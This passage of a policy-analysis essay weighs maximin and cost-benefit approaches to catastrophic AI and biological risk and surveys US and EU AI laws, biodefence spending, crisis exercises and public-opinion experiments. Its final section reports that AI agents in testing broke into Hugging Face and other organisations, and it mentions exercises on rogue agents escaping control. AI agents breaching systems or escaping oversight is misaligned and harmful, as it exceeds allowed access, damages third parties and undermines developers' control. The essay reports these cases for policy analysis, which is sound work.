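The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and economists still call a situation without usable probabilities "Knightian". Sunstein has become more careful about recommending maximin in such situations. In his 2002 essay he simply called it reasonable. In *Maximin* (2019), he called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it would probably leave people worse off, but thought it might make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities. His 2024 paper applies the argument to AI.

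The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a simple case. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks much wiser. Maximin selects B because a slap is the better of the two worst outcomes.

Gardiner built on John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when people cannot rely on any probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the rule guarantees, and have only other options that risk outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic, which excludes disasters that people have merely imagined.

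Economists have objected that only someone with an unlimited dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people know the odds, and maximin is for cases in which they don't. He grants that the objection has force when people know the range of probabilities. If the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict follower of maximin would still give up almost anything to remove it. A government that applied maximin to biological attacks while it had a usable range of estimates would likewise be neglecting probability.

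The condition about gains is usually the hardest to meet. Gardiner's cautious chooser gives up $50, but Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Nobody needs a rule to tell them to avoid a possible catastrophe when doing so requires giving up almost nothing. Governments need advice about precautions that require large sacrifices, and the argument for maximin is much weaker in those cases.

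A precaution can also lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a government is considering whether to forbid AI companies to answer detailed questions about viruses. Without the ban, the worst case is an engineered pandemic. With it, the worst case might be a natural pandemic in which millions die because scientists without the best tools took an extra year to make a vaccine. Under maximin, officials would compare the two death tolls and choose the option with the smaller one, even if one pandemic were 100 times more likely than the other. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes this objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against harms that science has not yet proved. It argues that the principle, applied strictly, "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Harvard's Belfer Center finds the same tension in biology, where excessive rules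 could slow medical research and weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

How much this matters depends on the safeguard. A ban on all virology questions might seriously damage medicine, while a filter that stopped only the few most dangerous requests and let approved laboratories through might do it very little harm. With such a filter, Rawls's condition about gains would nearly hold, and maximin would be a reasonable guide even for someone who distrusts every forecast.

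Maximin also gives poor advice when there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 of them, all with unknown odds, along with many lesser dangers, some of them extremely bad and up to 90% likely. If it followed maximin, the society might spend everything on one catastrophe and have nothing left for a harm that is very likely to happen.

Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. If allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst, maximin requires banning it, but most people would think the possible loss too small to justify a ban. Officials can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

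He has no formula for the hardest cases. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he names AI as an example. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". Readers who know his work on probability neglect might have expected him to worry more about the downsides.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

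Some people argue that governments should spend heavily to prevent catastrophes because human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call this a longtermist argument and say it "overshoots". If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for a minuscule reduction in the risk, such as cutting pensions and health care to build underground colonies. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley look for an argument that counts only people alive today or in the near future.

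Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI as possible causes. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% in a decade. They propose a package of safeguards costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that it would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

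The rest is the kind of calculation American agencies already do for road safety. With a world population below nine billion, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in a global catastrophe. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year, as though all the benefit came ten years later, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of that, or $517 billion, so the package would be worth its cost even if it helped no one else.

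These assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the claimed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a huge number of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000. They call this a low bar, but they have no measurement to support the claim. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. If the whole risk over the decade were smaller than that, the package would cost more than its benefits were worth even if it worked perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody knows whether the risk is above or below that level.

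Shulman and Thornley have a better answer for pandemics. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 in a century, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the chance from 1% to 0.8% a year would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. One pandemic per century is very little evidence, and they simply assume that their measures would prevent a fifth of the risk. But the argument doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented, and it meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that a policy should help even if the risk from AI is negligible.

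The itemised estimate in their notes totals about $320 billion. Nearly $300 billion of that would pay for biological defence, such as new vaccines, protective equipment and a network that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in rivers and sewage. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. Mauroni might like much of this list, since most of the money would also protect people from natural pandemics.

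### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The same method makes very small probabilities look important. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. Hardly anyone could say whether the true chance is 1 in 65,000 or 1 in 65 million, and one could easily invent other disasters and claim similar odds for them.

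Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything we might give up. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, preventing it is always everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is. If 10 trillion future lives matter as much as present ones, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth as much as saving 10,000 present lives for certain, and a government that accepted this calculation would put it ahead of most of its current work. Narayanan and Kapoor think a milder form of the problem arises even when future generations are left out, because with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development.

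Counting only present people limits how much spending a tiny probability can justify. At $7 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is worth only about $2.3 million. Shulman and Thornley would allow more spending for future generations if citizens were willing to pay for it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

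A limit on the loss cannot deal with a long list of unlikely disasters, because 1,000 separate one-in-a-million threats to the whole population would justify spending up to $2.3 trillion. Officials need to ask for some evidence before adding a disaster to the list. Gardiner requires that a threat be realistic, and a 1986 American rule says agencies should consider remote catastrophes only if credible science supports them. AI-assisted biological attacks would pass such a test, but whether human extinction by AI would pass is part of the dispute.

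When a risk is very small, officials may be unable to tell whether a safeguard would raise or lower it. Pausing AI development in one country might prevent a catastrophe, or it might give the lead to a more reckless country. If both effects are equally plausible, they cancel out and the expected benefit is close to zero, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Even a large risk doesn't justify every measure against it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that judging a policy requires an estimate of what it would change, and a forecast of doom doesn't include one. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should still reject a ban on AI if it would remove little of that risk and cost more than the reduction was worth.

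### A billion-dollar safeguard

The break-even method can help evaluate safeguards against biological attacks. Righetti estimates that AI would add about $100 billion a year in expected loss if it became good enough to pass his two tests. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it removed 1% of that added loss. If his estimate is 100 times too high, the added loss is only $1 billion a year, and the safeguard would have to remove all of it to break even.

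| If the $100 billion estimate is | Added expected loss per year | Share a $1 billion safeguard must remove | Share a $100 million safeguard must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times too low | $400 billion | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| correct | $100 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 times too high | $10 billion | 10% | 1% |
| 100 times too high | $1 billion | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 times too high | $100 million | cannot pay | 100% |

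The first row allows for the likelihood that Righetti's figure is a median, with an average about four times as large.

An official can use the table without deciding who is right about the odds. Someone who thinks Righetti's estimate is five times too high should still support a $1 billion safeguard that removes 10% of the risk, because it would need to remove only 5% to be worth its cost. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey expected a package of safeguards to remove about 90% of the risk that AI would add. If they were right and the package cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth the cost unless Righetti's estimate were more than about 90 times too high.

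The method also guards against probability neglect, because halving the estimated probability doubles the share of the risk that a safeguard must remove. An official who required the same share in every row of the table would be ignoring probability.

However, the table assumes that AI can already do what Righetti's two tests require, and the trial of mid-2025 models did not find that it could. An official who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this year's models could pass should use $20 billion instead of $100 billion, and the $1 billion safeguard would then have to remove 5% of the risk to break even.

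It also moves some of the uncertainty to the safeguard's effectiveness. Someone who has no idea how likely an attack is may have no better idea whether a safeguard would stop 1% of attacks or 30%. The surveyed experts' estimate of nine-tenths is itself a forecast.

The $1 billion may also be only part of the cost. Suppose that the safeguard blocks legitimate research and that 1,000 people a year die for lack of treatments it would have produced. At Righetti's figure of $8.75 million a life, these deaths add $8.75 billion to the cost, and the safeguard must now remove almost 10% of the risk to be worthwhile. Nobody knows the number of deaths from forgone research, but leaving it out assumes that it is zero, the same mistake that Price and others accuse officials of making about AI catastrophes.

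A national government also has to decide whose deaths to count. If the deaths in an epidemic fell evenly across the world, about 4% of the victims would be American. A US agency that counted only them, as Shulman and Thornley do, would put the added loss at about $4 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would have to remove a quarter of the risk to justify its cost. If several countries shared the cost, each could accept a much smaller reduction.

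A safeguard can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of the money. Removing 1% of Righetti's added risk would save about 120 lives a year on average. If $1 billion spent on treating tuberculosis would save 1,000, the government should spend it there first. Safeguards also overlap. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer research and a network for detecting new pathogens would each halve the risk of an engineered pandemic. Either one alone would lower a 1% risk to 0.5%, but adding the other would lower it only to 0.25%, so the second purchase is worth half as much as the first.

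## Whether laws and budgets have followed the vivid threat

If vivid worst cases distort policy, recent AI laws should focus on engineered pathogens, and governments should have shifted money towards countering them. If officials neglect catastrophic AI risk, there should be little of either. Since 2023, American officials have named the biological threat in most of their major documents on advanced AI, but they have spent little new money on it, and by 2026 they were focusing more on cyberattacks.

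### What the laws cover

The table compares how the main measures treat four kinds of danger.

| Measure | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Own subsection and a lower reporting threshold | One of three listed dangers | One of three listed dangers | Sections on jobs, civil rights, privacy and consumers |
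| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | One of about 30 headings | Three headings | Part of a heading on research | Headings on jobs and on faked evidence in court |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Listed | Listed | Listed | Outside their scope |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, 2025 | One of four listed risks | One of four | One of four | Manipulation is listed, and the EU's AI Act covers others |
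| US executive order, June 2026 | Not a main subject | Main subject | Not a main subject | Not a main subject |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is the critics' best evidence that policy has followed the vivid threat. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biden also directed officials to write rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

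But biological models are much smaller than the largest chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed nearly all of them. The order also listed cyberattacks and evading human control as dangerous abilities, alongside help with weapons. Safety took up only one of its eight main sections.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that he soon told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. A president who was very afraid of a pathogen would probably have kept the biological provisions. The DNA rules lasted until May 2025, when Trump told officials to revise or replace them within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version, and in June 2026 Sam Altman and others signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening.

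The biosecurity section of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan promised to make federally funded institutions use suppliers that screen orders, much as Biden had. Most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals only with catastrophic risks. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53. The EU's code, which developers can sign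 to show they comply with the AI Act, covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation.

California's lawmakers defined the severity of a catastrophe in numbers but described its probability with only two adjectives. Their law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which is the kind of process regulation Casper and his co-authors favour. This paperwork costs about the same whichever danger is more likely. The law would look like probability neglect if it required expensive protection against every danger on its list.

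The list also covers more than the threat of one person making a virus, which Hersman and Nelson think companies worry about too much. It includes chemical weapons but not home-made explosives, which Hersman and Nelson are also concerned about. The Action Plan does mention explosives.

Lawmakers have also addressed everyday harms. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots about two weeks after signing SB 53. Most of the EU's AI Act covers ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and lending.

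### The order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that is mainly about computer security. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government early access to their newest models. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, plays a central part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks and deadlines, including 30 days for officials to prioritize the security of military and intelligence computer systems.

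An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order would have given the government 90 days with each model before release, while the final order allows 30. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump had planned to sign the earlier version in late May but held back after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) likewise reports that complaints about overregulation sank the draft. Whatever officials feared from AI, they still took companies' concerns about the burden of precautions into account.

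Different offices may now also handle biology and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests advanced models, had been responsible for evaluating cyber capabilities as well as other dangers. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles warns that a separate process for cyber capabilities could confuse companies about which agency to work with.

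Outsiders could not check how much weight the new reviews gave to biology. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking Trump to publish the framework behind the reviews. Later that month he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on what they called "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments cover risk management in general and do not prioritize any one threat.

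### Alarm without much spending

Arnold and Mauroni claim that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been flat for 20 years. The Pentagon's published requests broadly support this, at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in most years since the mid-2000s.

Arnold and Mauroni don't mention inflation. Prices have risen by about 60% since 2006, so a budget that stayed flat in dollars now buys over a third less. But the 20 years they cover begin after the surge in spending that followed the anthrax letters, so a flat budget may have preserved an unusually high level of spending. Either way, a flat budget is poor evidence that officials have over-invested because of AI. Arnold and Mauroni also name no programme that has lost funding because the money went to work on AI-assisted bioweapons.

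Civilian agencies also spend money on defending against biological threats. In 2024 Congress gave nearly $3 billion to the main programmes that develop and stockpile vaccines, drugs and equipment for emergencies, but these programmes long predate fears about chatbots. Congress did not provide the $88 billion over five years that Biden requested in 2022 to prepare for future pandemics. In August 2025 the health department began to cancel 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind some of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

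The government has spent very little on testing AI models. In 2024 Congress allowed about $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That money had to cover every kind of danger from AI and was about 1% of the value of the VaxGen contract for anthrax vaccine.

The closures that Arnold and Mauroni list also have little to do with AI. In 2013, Congress ended an annual report on efforts to stop the spread of these weapons. The Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019. Yearly conferences that had brought technical experts and policy staff together since 2008 declined after a different command took them over in 2018, and ended after 2023. Much of this happened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

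The Trump administration has since closed or shrunk more offices, including the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction and the FBI's directorate for the same threat. The Air Force shut its Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies in 2025 to save money, although the centre cost little. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that she would fold the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other parts of her organisation, along with a centre for intelligence on cyber threats. Since officials cut both, they were probably not moving resources from one danger to the other.

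This looks more like alarm without spending than over-investment. It supports the view that officials neglect the danger, but only if the danger is large enough to deserve more money. Officials who judged AI-assisted attacks very unlikely would also have spent little, though that makes it harder to explain why strategy documents mention the attacks so often. Perhaps they do so because mentioning a threat requires no spending and protects officials from the accusation that they ignored it.

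### A new priority for biodefence

On July 7, 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior officials, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan for ending the threat of pandemics and biological attacks. The change followed a public meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and was the first addition since the commission drew up the plan in 2021, according to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. The decision does not commit anyone to spending money. Despite its official-sounding name, the commission is privately funded, according to its *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026).

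The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in six areas without specifying an amount. The areas include disease surveillance, faster development of drugs and vaccines, tools for tracing the origin of an outbreak, and secure facilities for testing AI models before release. Many of these would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the case for them doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk from terrorists.

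The commission gives no estimate of that risk. It cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote better plans for acquiring biological weapons with help from an advanced AI model. It does not mention the laboratory trial of 153 novices, in which those with AI did no better than those without it. Three of its seven endnotes cite OpenAI or an open letter with Altman as the first signatory. Companies know their own models better than anyone, but an official who read only this document would not learn that some of the best evidence points the other way.

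The commission's remarks about current policy are better evidence of neglect. It notes that no federal framework requires developers to assess biological risks before releasing a model, and that the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the ability to assess them.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biotechnology and security, also comes from former officials. Its lead author was Biden's homeland security adviser. Former officials can recommend new priorities without having to take the money from anywhere else.

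### Safeguards that companies pay for

Developers have gone further than governments in restricting what users can do. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not offer protein design and other biology research features for general use in its most capable model. In the same week, the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The restriction therefore also keeps useful tools from some legitimate researchers.

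None of this appears in a public budget. Arnold and Mauroni warn that companies that treat possible threats as plausible ones could lose millions of dollars and the public's trust without making anyone much safer. If Righetti's estimate of the danger were even roughly right, a few million dollars would be a small price. The loss of useful research could be much larger, but nobody has measured it.

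Hersman and Nelson's complaint that the focus is too narrow fits companies better than governments, because the laws in California, New York and the EU also cover chemical weapons. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out that company safeguards are also limited because people can download and modify open models and run them without any company's oversight.

### What officials choose inside a worst case

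Exercises show more directly how people respond to a gripping scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. Participants played members of a US National Security Council committee, discussing a crisis and recommending a response. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus had escaped by accident and caused a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

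According to Shenk and colleagues, the policies participants recommended depended consistently on a few judgements, including whether AI transforms biological threats or only makes existing ones somewhat worse, and whether restricting AI models would achieve more than pursuing particular attackers. If participants had been too frightened to weigh evidence, their recommendations would not have depended on these judgements. The capability participants ranked highest was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help against influenza.

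The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, ran a smaller exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes how 14 leaders and experts followed a fictional pandemic that an extremist group had started with an engineered virus. By the end of the scenario, the virus had killed 60 million people, about 7% of those infected.

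None of the 14 wanted to "wait and see", but they did not choose the most drastic options either. They preferred managed access, in which developers check who users are before letting them use the most powerful biological tools, and expected it to do little harm to science if designed well. They also liked rewarding researchers who follow safety rules, for example by making grants conditional on compliance. Most wanted to reject limits on the data used to train biological models, or explore them only in narrow cases, because so much of the data is already public. They disagreed sharply about punishments, and some dismissed codes of conduct as "security theater". They showed little enthusiasm for new international regimes and warned that hasty measures could create a false sense of security.

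The story may have convinced participants that governments should act, without making them careless about what governments should do. That is some evidence against a simple version of the distortion argument, in which fear leads directly to excessive measures. But the participants were specialists, and role-playing a crisis for a few hours is easier than facing frightened voters.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on catastrophic risks, paid for the exercise, and some of the 14 participants were probably ready to act before it began. Two worked for Twist Bioscience, a company that sells synthetic DNA. Another, Gerald Epstein, had warned Congress about bioterrorism in 2005.

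The designers based the virus's rate of spread on outbreaks of a related natural virus, which avoided one of the faults Leitenberg found in Dark Winter. But they chose its severity to suit the story and assumed that nobody was immune and that no vaccine would arrive for more than a year. Several participants called the scenario realistic "despite their assumed low probability" of such events, and the group judged it plausible without giving a numerical probability. Arnold and Mauroni's title, *Possible Is Not Plausible*, is aimed at this kind of judgement.

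The foreword has a more serious fault. In it, the exercise's two co-chairs write that Anthropic "found" that its latest model could help someone with a basic technical background develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's announcement had said only that the company could not rule this out, and there was no new experiment between the announcement and the foreword.

Neither exercise can show whether participants neglected probability, because the pandemic always happened and nobody varied the odds. Advice from another workshop on AI and biology might reduce the problem. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* reports that experts there recommended moving from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators, with responses agreed in advance for each level of danger.

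### Whether warnings of catastrophe displace other concerns

Fear of one danger could draw public concern away from another even if budgets stayed the same. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument and attributes versions of it to the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. In Gebru's version, the people who warn of extinction are the ones investing heavily in AI companies, and their warnings divert attention from the harm AI is already doing.

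Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions that warned of catastrophe, others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read five with good news about AI. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

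The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. In the first experiment, they rated only capability. As intended, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

People did not become less concerned about present harms. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. This is closer to a general rise in worry about AI than to one worry displacing another.

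In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the seriousness of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. But all its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British, so it remains possible that reading about catastrophe distracts people in Britain from present harms.

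In the third experiment, people rated catastrophes much less likely than present harms but about equally serious if they happened, so they could tell an outcome's probability apart from its size. The similar seriousness ratings are stranger, since the catastrophes included human extinction and the present harms included biased decisions and lost jobs. Wiener's "mass numbing" may explain this, or the ten-point scale may not have gone high enough to show the difference. Either way, people who think like this are more likely to underweight the size of a catastrophe than its probability.

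The experiments have clear limits as a test of displacement. Reading five headlines once is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a minister who funds one programme has less money for another. And the critics of biosecurity policy worry about neglect of chemical weapons and influenza, not of biased algorithms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is suitably cautious, claiming only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human, likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

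The limited evidence about institutions agrees with the experiments. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI followed months of public argument about extinction, yet it had long sections on jobs, privacy and discrimination. Two days after he signed it, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that included AI's present effects. These examples don't prove that extinction warnings took nothing from other causes, since the foundations might have given more without the warnings, but they make a large displacement effect less likely. The national stockpile's purchases of anthrax vaccine remain a much better example of displacement than anything in the record on AI.

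### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Officials could now compare a vivid but hypothetical worst case with a less deadly danger that had already occurred.

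The break-ins cannot explain the June order, because Trump signed it more than a month earlier. The administration already wanted to see new models early, mainly because it feared cyberattacks. Escaping agents had also been the subject of worst-case exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one in which participants advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

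Lawmakers moved faster after July. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were proposing measures out of fear that developers could lose control of their models. By September 10, senators including Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, were negotiating a joint safety bill. Three years of warnings about chatbots and pathogens had produced mainly reporting rules, many of which Trump revoked, and rules on DNA orders, which he told officials to rewrite.

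Officials could reasonably react more strongly to the break-ins, which are evidence of how often AI agents might escape and attack real companies. But LaCasse relates that people who knew of the negotiations told Semafor the bill was largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI would get out of control. His departure was a gripping story about one person, and it gave less information about the odds than the break-ins did. Senators may still have learned something from it, since he had seen the company's work from inside.

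Congress is still working on biological threats, but its recent bills are mostly not about a lone attacker with a chatbot. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would have had the Defense Department define levels of advanced AI by their most important capabilities. It listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities alongside cyberattack, autonomy and deception. Two bills from September would protect biotechnology companies and genetic data from malicious actors, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. A third, from October, would require the Secretary of Defense to plan for hostile states' military use of biotechnology, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address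 Biotechnology* (2026). That is close to what Arnold and Mauroni say Washington has neglected.

By the end of the year, the break-ins had changed the discussion more than the law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Congress elected in November to work on data centres, the safety of advanced models, cybersecurity, jobs and civil rights. Members of both parties support requiring developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models. An earlier draft of one such bill, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*, refers to the size of a model's "anticipated benefits and catastrophic risks", so it at least mentions benefits alongside risks. But on December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form any AI legislation would take and that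 the states might move faster than Congress.

Data centres had meanwhile prompted more votes than pathogens or rogue agents. Crowell & Moring reports that in November voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. The Senate then voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from some of the electricity costs. People can notice a higher electricity bill without imagining a worst case. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many were thinking about power costs and how many about losing control of AI.
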